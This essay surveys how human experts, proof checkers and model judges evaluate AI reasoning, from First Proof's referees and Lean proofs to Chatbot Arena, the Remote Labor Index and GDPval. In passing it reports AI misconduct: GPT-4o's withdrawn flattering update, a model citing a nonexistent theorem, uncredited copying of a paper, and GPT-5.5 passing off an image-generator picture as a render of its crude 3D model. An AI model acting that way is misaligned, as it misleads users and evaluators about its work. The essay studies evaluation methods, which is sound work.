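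Other schemes mark the reasoning in parts. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* divided a kidney specialist's reasoning into nine steps. Four specialists independently gave each step 0 for incorrect, 1 for reasonable but suboptimal, or 2 for correct. They saw the outputs in random order without the models' names, and a researcher who was also blinded combined the marks. Marks for each step can show where the reasoning went wrong, which a single grade can't. The study covered only nine cases, and the specialists who marked the outputs had also chosen the cases.

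### Agreement beyond chance

Two referees who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they barely read the proofs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two markers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a proof, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two referees mark 100 difficult proofs:

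| | Second referee passes | Second referee fails |
|---|---|---|
| First referee passes | 5 | 8 |
| First referee fails | 7 | 80 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. The first passes 13% and the second 12%, so by chance they would both pass $0.13 \times 0.12$ of the proofs and both fail $0.87 \times 0.88$. Adding these gives a chance agreement of $p_e \approx 0.78$. Kappa is then $(0.85-0.78)/(1-0.78)$, or about 0.31. If each had passed about half the proofs, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

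The low kappa reflects real disagreement. Of the 20 proofs that at least one referee passed, both passed only five, so the referees are much less help in identifying correct proofs than the 85% agreement suggests. But kappa can also be low mainly because good proofs are rare, so it is best to publish the whole table with it.

When the grades have an order, a weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily than smaller ones. A common version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. On First Proof's scale, a disagreement between "flawless" and "reject" would count nine times as much as one between "flawless" and "minor revisions".

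Published agreement figures vary a lot. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, a study of treatment advice for a rare cancer, reports a weighted kappa of 0.647 between the median rating of five experts and the ratings of a model judge. Taking the median smooths out the experts' differences, so this figure doesn't show how well they agreed with each other. A critical blog post, *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation*, reports far lower agreement in another medical benchmark, where clinicians rated answers from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was only 0.10 to 0.20, though agreement was higher on a two-category scale. If these figures are right, a ranking of models by their average rating would have been fragile.

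Even a high kappa doesn't establish that the markers are right, because they can all overlook the same mistake. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an essay on how mathematicians accept proofs, cites work by Löwe that makes this point about journal referees. Fukui also lists failures of refereeing. Years after publishing a paper, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in it was wrong. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, were reportedly "99% certain" it was correct after years of work, but could not check all the computations. Experts can judge a proof accurately, but their agreement and reputation don't guarantee that they have.

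### What a final answer hides

Four of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch have a yes-or-no answer, so they would fit an ordinary benchmark. The referees' descriptions suggest that at least 12 of the 16 solutions to these problems reached the correct answer, but the referees passed only eight.

One of the failures was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. The question was whether the equation has at most one invariant measure, roughly a long-run statistical equilibrium. The model correctly answered that it does, but at the decisive point in its proof it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. This hid the main difficulty, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. ProofCouncil, a harness by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly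 calls the same model, reached the same answer, so both solutions would have received full marks if graded only against an answer key. All three referees called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. It differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

Graders cannot use an answer key for some tasks. A geometry problem set by Larry Guth, for example, asked for a proof of a given statement. ChatGPT attributed an equivalent theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem, and then deduced the result from it. Another problem asked which probabilities satisfy a certain inequality, and nobody knows the full answer. The human solution covers only probabilities up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil missed that range but settled other cases, including one family that the referees considered new, and they passed its solution.

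Across the problems, the referees noticed that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". This observation is more useful to a developer than a percentage score. It also helps mathematicians who use such systems decide which steps to check first.

The grades leave out much of what the referees found. ProofCouncil's solution to Schwartz's problem followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it at once, but it passed because the marking scheme gave most weight to correctness. The referees also marked only the finished proofs, so their verdicts don't show whether a model's chain of thought followed the same reasoning.

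### From olympiads to research problems

In early 2025, reasoning models scored much lower when experts marked their proofs than they did in answer-only contests. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' proofs for the six problems in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25% of the points, and the others earned less than 5%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had scored far higher on the answer-only AIME, but the olympiad problems are harder, so the requirement for a proof doesn't explain the whole difference.

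That summer, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The official judges graded Google DeepMind's solutions, but OpenAI had three former olympiad medallists mark its proofs. Epoch AI's newsletter mistakenly credits the official judges with grading both. OpenAI published its proofs, so others could check them, but a score is less convincing when the company picks its own markers.

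Later in 2025, IMProofBench tested ten models on research-level problems. GPT-5 did best, with complete solutions to 22%.

In First Proof's second batch, the referees and editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, which covered seven of the ten problems. Howlett gives the best system's score as six or seven and attributes the uncertainty to answers near the threshold. The editors passed ProofCouncil's solutions to six problems. Server errors at OpenAI kept it from producing a solution to another, which Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved that problem and four others. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200, against $117 for ChatGPT alone.

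The third batch followed in October 2026. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36. Every problem had at least one correct solution. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a valid but plagiarised proof no longer had to receive the same grade as a properly credited one. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

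Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing got zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability $p$ of being correct scores $2p-1$ on average, so a system should submit only when $p$ is above one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, an Anthropic system, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. The open-weight entrant, Humanize, got none right.

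Expert marking doesn't remove the problem of small samples. If ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as GPT-6 Astra and two more, the systems differ on only two problems, and if they were equally good, one system would win both half the time by chance. The rise between the two batches is also uncertain, because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

It is also hard to add a model after the referees have finished. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a system called Ansatz that attempted the same problems later. A language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers, and the paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. They shouldn't go in the same table as the referees' scores.

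### What a proof checker can take over

In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid, and anyone can run it. For proofs written this way, a program can judge correctness as well as an expert can, contrary to the premise that no program can.

Fukui separates five jobs that a referee does: checking the argument for gaps, checking that it proves what it claims to prove, judging whether the result matters, judging whether others can understand and use it, and influencing who gets credit. The kernel does the first job completely and none of the last three. For the second, it can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what it should.

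Software can check a proof that is far too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof, written with Claude, is more than 17 million lines of Lean, and the four-page note released with it doesn't contain the argument. No panel could have read the proof in any reasonable time, but within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument, and people are still working out how to explain it.

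The formal statement was reliable partly because experts had written and examined it years earlier. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg had noticed that an early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at 1, where the actual function is undefined. If Lean had assigned zero, that version would have been false for a trivial reason. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes that point.

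Writing a proof in Lean can also reveal a gap that its author has missed. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper arguing that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it very likely that the paper contained an error, declined to look for it and suggested Lean. The reviewer was right about the error. To write the proof in Lean, Fukui had to state one claim separately, and it then became clear that the manuscript hadn't proved it. The paper had relied on certain polynomials not being perfect squares, but such a polynomial can still take square values. For example, $t^2+1$ isn't the square of a polynomial, but when $t=0$ it equals 1, which is a square number.

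### Testing models on open problems

Lean can check a proof without a known answer, so evaluators can use it to test models on problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures mentioned earlier, uses unsolved questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model can prove or disprove a conjecture. A checking program compares the submitted theorem with the trusted statement, rejects any extra assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

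The benchmark responds to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about the successes that AI companies announce. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most of these successes did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, he said, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. It is also unclear how much mathematicians guided the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems.

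Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Further attempts showed that GPT-6 Astra could solve both problems consistently. It solved one in all six attempts that reached a verdict and the other in all four.

Those extra attempts, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. That disproof cost $405, so it does not count towards the 3%.

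Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. The 17 can't serve as a model's score, because the solutions came from different systems with different budgets, after an unknown number of failed attempts. But they show that the 3% was far below the limit of what AI could do with these problems.

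The score may also understate mathematical ability because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results not yet in Lean's library. A proof that one of the conjectures implies a more famous open problem would impress mathematicians but receive no credit.

Human judgement still shapes the test before and after the runs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and describes the choice as personal and subjective. He also checked the AI translations into Lean. After the runs, he and Adamczewski tried to count the distinct arguments among the repeated solutions. On a first look, they thought that six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, but they expect to need time to form a proper opinion.

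### Checking 372 results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Some of the results are first-rate. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded this result six weeks later.

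The release answers some of Tao's complaints, though less fully than a controlled benchmark does.

| What announcements tend to leave out | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Reported for all 68 conjectures | 372 results from about 4,000 problems |
| Cost | At most $300 per attempt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average |
| Human guidance | None during the attempt | Prompts published for ten results |
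| Earlier literature | No known solution; novelty still needs expert judgement | The same |
| Other models on the same problems | Five models | None |

About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The other 200 or so rely on human readers to check them, as proofs usually do. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

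For the results that have Lean proofs, somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that any of them did. Some statements are much easier to check than others. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can check it quickly. A problem that needs many new definitions leaves more room for mistakes.

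People also need to trace what a result depends on. One paper argues that no algorithm can tell, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, extending a famous result about whole numbers. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee who found no fault in those 62 pages would therefore have checked only part of the argument.

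Judging novelty takes a different kind of experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions deeply creative. Neither a proof assistant's kernel nor most mathematicians outside his field can make that kind of judgement.

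### Models as judges

Experts can't read every proof when hundreds arrive at once, so the natural response is to use models to check them first. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, runs GPT-5.5 three times on each proof and accepts the proof if at least two runs approve it. Experts audit selected cases. The score is an acceptance rate, which equals the rate of correct proofs only if GPT-5.5's verdicts are reliable.

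*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses models in a more modest role, to discard bad proofs before experts see them. The first stage of the system searches for possible errors in the whole proof, then in ever smaller parts. The second decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, which is easier than judging a whole solution. On proofs from First Proof, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the same model scored 0.90 at separating serious errors from minor or imaginary ones and 0.68 at separating valid solutions from invalid ones.

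Suppose that a share $p$ of the proofs are valid, that the filter correctly rejects a share $t$ of the invalid ones, and that it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the valid ones. The number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-f)}.$$

If one proof in ten is valid, experts without a filter read ten proofs for each valid one. On the First Proof material, with $f$ at no more than 5%, simple voting by the model rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs, which would cut the ten to about seven. The two-stage system, after some extra training, rejected 62.3%, which would cut the ten to between four and five. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same proofs they used for evaluation, so these rates may be somewhat optimistic. On the other hand, they deliberately used fairly weak models.

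With stronger models, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed, and the main conclusions still held after revision. In another paper, the system found an error that both human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These results are good evidence that models can help with refereeing, but weaker evidence that they can replace referees, because experts still decided which errors were real.

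Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would match about half, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.20 and 0.54. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

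The contrast with proofs is unsurprising, since a second reader can confirm whether a proof has a serious gap, but nobody can check a research proposal that way until somebody carries out the research. The experts' 77% also means that they would disagree with the labels almost a quarter of the time, so their judgement is a rather noisy standard, though still a better one than the models provide.

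### Work beyond the marker's own ability

Even if models become better than the best experts, experts may still be able to mark their proofs, because following an argument is usually easier than finding it. The three people who contributed the heat-equation problem took four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil produced a different proof, stronger in one respect, and referees confirmed it during a two-day meeting.

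This advantage shrinks when the work is long or badly written. One referee called a correct solution in lattice theory "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its technical arguments were tangled together and the reasons for them were missing. A model that writes many such proofs could exhaust the people who check them, even if they are able to understand each one. Evaluators can shift some of this work to the model by marking exposition separately, as First Proof now does, or by requiring a formal proof. If they do neither, they should report an argument that nobody could follow as unverified rather than wrong, since it may be correct.

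Outside mathematics, markers may also reward or punish things that have little to do with quality. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, models' answers got better ratings than clinicians' on most measures, but they were also much longer. The length gave the models room to mention more possible diagnoses and precautions, although they included no more irrelevant material. The extra detail may have been useful, or it may just have looked thorough.

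Markers can have the opposite bias and penalise reasoning that differs from their own. *Intelligence without intuition* reports that five physiotherapy experts judged three reasoning models to be competent or proficient, but found weaknesses in logical coherence, empathy and intuition. Intuition was the greatest weakness, and also where the models' reasoning differed most from the experts' own. That difference could be a failing or another way to reach an equally good decision. The First Proof referees could settle such a question by checking an unfamiliar proof step by step. An expert who reads a treatment plan can only predict whether it will help, and would have to follow the patients to find out.

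## People judging answers and complete pieces of work

Most users of a reasoning model read its answer and decide whether they like it, without checking each step. Chatbot Arena, a free website, has collected such reactions since April 2023 and turned them into one of the most widely cited rankings in AI. In other evaluations, people make more demanding judgements, such as whether a client would accept a finished piece of work, or how well an AI agent handled a real task that lasted days.

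### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks for comparisons because a large crowd of strangers is unlikely to use a marking scale consistently. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

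A simple share of wins would be too high for a model that had met weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that

$$P(m \text{ beats } m')=\frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}.$$

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This works even for two models that have never met, as long as other opponents connect them. The published ratings put the strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

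$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A model rated 50 points above another should win $1/(1+10^{-0.125})$, or about 57%, of the votes between them. Ignoring ties, it takes about 190 direct votes to establish a 50-point lead at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 4,600 to establish a 10-point lead.

Each model gets a single rating, which averages its performance over whatever visitors happen to ask. In a small comparison by Chiang and colleagues, which used a model as the judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama 2 on 97% of prompts about programming games but only 53% of prompts about films. If more visitors asked about films, the gap between the two ratings would shrink, even if neither model changed.

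To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a sample of battles, using a search engine to verify facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because every battle in the sample pitted GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, and each set of judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 76% to 89% of cases. Two people who voted at random at those rates would agree 67% to 75% of the time, again ignoring ties.

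A ranking can stay the same despite many random mistakes in individual votes, because those mistakes narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. Tastes that most voters share are a bigger problem, because collecting more votes doesn't remove their effect.

### What voters reward

Voters tend to favour long answers, and answers with headings, lists and bold type. In August 2024 the operators introduced a correction called style control, which adds these features to the formula:

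$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\xi_m-\xi_{m'}+\beta\,(z_m-z_{m'}).$$

Here $z$ describes an answer's length and formatting, and $\beta$ is the weight that voters give to them. Software estimates $\beta$ and the models' strengths together from the votes, so a model should get no credit for wins that come from style alone. Length mattered most. Under the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction can go too far when an answer is longer for a good reason, because the formula will count part of its advantage as style.

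Flattery is harder to correct for, because software can't count it the way it counts words. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it praised and agreed with users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Before the release, some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users had gone well. The trial's favourable numbers came from the same kind of quick reaction that Arena collects.

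A model can also gain votes through a friendly conversational style. In the same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". This matters more for a reasoning model than for a chatbot that people use for fun. Voters can easily miss a wrong answer given in a friendly tone, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors.

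Voters' standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines many months of public votes on fixed versions of models and concludes that people have become more demanding. This affects ratings less, because the same voter judges both models in a battle. But more demanding voters also choose "both are bad" more often, so a rise in the share of those votes doesn't show that models are getting worse.

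### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company that can test several unreleased versions on Arena, then release the one with the best rating, gains an advantage even if the versions are equally good. Suppose that $N$ versions all have true rating $R$, and that each measured rating has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measured rating will on average be

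$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{best}}]=R+c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first months of 2025, while the academic laboratories apparently tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

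LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these scores agree within their margins of error. They do, but a company that picks the best of many results benefits from random error. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 21 points too high. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is lower mainly because more votes reduce the error. It adds that the bias disappears as new votes come in after the release. LMArena also rejects a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because it uses an arbitrary spread between versions. The simulation is a weak part of the paper's case anyway, since the text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

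The versions a company tests usually differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The Decoder reports that Arena's operators think it is good if testing helps companies find the version people like best. That would be true if a rating were only supposed to measure what Arena's voters like, but it is supposed to measure more than that.

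Many readers treat the leaderboard as a measure of general ability, so a model version chosen to win votes is less informative to them than one chosen for other reasons.

Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators reply that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result doesn't show the same gain on Arena itself. They also dispute Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the battles, giving 40.9% instead. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

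Arena first responded to the criticism by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing. The answer doesn't solve the problem, because a company can still choose which version to release after seeing the scores. LMArena then promised to state publicly that any company may test several versions, and to mark the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 quietly withdrawn models, against 47 on the official list. LMArena also said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label, but with 2,000 votes each, the best of ten identical versions would still score about 12 points too high at first.

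### Freelance projects and the client's standard

Blind votes can also be used to judge longer pieces of work. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data-science reports and records their reasons. But a preference between two reports doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, addresses this by comparing an AI agent's work with work a professional has already done.

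In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from experienced freelancers. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, which took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as at least equal to the professional's, or find it better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the two favourable verdicts.

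The team first tried detailed checklists for each project. Some work met every item and still looked unprofessional, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement with written reasons instead. In their reasons, evaluators reported poor quality in 45.6% of the early agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have risen very quickly since then. The project counts below follow from the percentages.

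| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard doesn't give confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the margin of error at 41.3% is about six points either way. So Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

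Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better harnesses rather than better models. The original tests allowed $30 per project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes budgets of $50 for the July results, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours of running time and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. These changes make the test fairer to the models, since a client cares about the result and not the number of drafts.

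Fable 5's July score was initially 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of 240 projects. Even if the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6% and kept its lead.

### How far to trust the evaluators

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of their verdicts, and call this high reliability. But so few projects were accepted in 2025 that this figure is almost no evidence of reliability. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. The results for comparisons between two agents are more informative. Evaluators choosing among three options agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and gave opposite verdicts in only 5.9% of cases.

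Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict. That is enough time to reject a corrupt file or a childish drawing, but finding a subtle fault in good work takes longer. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between evaluators to fall as the agents improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. With 41% of projects now accepted, this matters a great deal because many more verdicts depend on faults that are easy to miss. Agreement would also be more informative now, because two evaluators accepting projects at random at that rate would agree only about half the time.

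Like First Proof's referees, the evaluators know which work came from AI. The professional's version also counts as a success by definition, which doesn't mean that a second freelancer with the same brief would score 100%.

Replacing the evaluators with a model has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human figure of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

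| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its weakness, like the agents', was that it couldn't use professional software well. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. An evaluator can discover this by opening the 3D file. The new harness may also have made judging harder, because the agents had already revised their work repeatedly to satisfy another AI critic.

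The automation rate gives a $50 job the same weight as a $10,000 one. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. A score of 41.3% therefore means that evaluators accepted that share of a broad but filtered set of self-contained projects, not that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. It is still a very large change in thirteen months.

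### GDPval and blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations and are based on work they had done. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. For the main results, on a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked the deliverables without knowing which came from a person.

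The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The procedure also required a lot of expert time. Each comparison took more than an hour, and each model had nine comparisons per task, so evaluating one model takes nearly 2,000 hours if experts make every comparison separately. The equivalent for the Remote Labor Index is about 140 hours.

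In Patwardhan and colleagues' first results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, so the ranking depended partly on how much the experts cared about each. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files as images before submitting them, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

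The best score on the Remote Labor Index in the same month was 2.5%. Differences in tasks and grading may explain the gap. GDPval tasks come with precise instructions and mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models better than animation or 3D design. GDPval experts also only judge which of two deliverables they prefer, even if a client would send both back. Two sound tests could therefore have supported opposite headlines, with GDPval cited as evidence that AI "matches professionals" and the index as evidence that it "can't do real jobs".

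Experts agreed with each other on 71% of GDPval comparisons. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them on 66%. If ties are rare and each side wins about half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.42 and 0.32. The 71% is thus better evidence of real agreement than the 94.4% from the Remote Labor Index, although it is lower. Disagreement among the experts also makes the grader's five-point shortfall look smaller than it is, because a grader can come close to their rate of agreement and still make errors of its own. OpenAI recommends using human experts and doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute for them.

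By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons by human experts. Many later results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis in which a model does the grading. It rates models against each other, so its ratings can't be compared directly with the win rates against professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. These counts help in estimating cost, but they don't show whether a professional would accept the work.

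### One long task in the real world

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one request. Real work often involves finding out what is missing, dealing with other organisations and recovering when something breaks. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue for testing agents under those conditions. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually outside a sealed test environment. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and they judge the result mainly by reading logs of its actions.

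They argue that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so benchmark scores can overstate ability on other tasks. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail a shopping task because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A person can step in to solve it during a single run, but not during hundreds of runs.

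The group, which calls its project CRUX, began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to obtain security certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by Apple's staff. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The team first did two dry runs, without contacting Apple, to find faults in the set-up. They then told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

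The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

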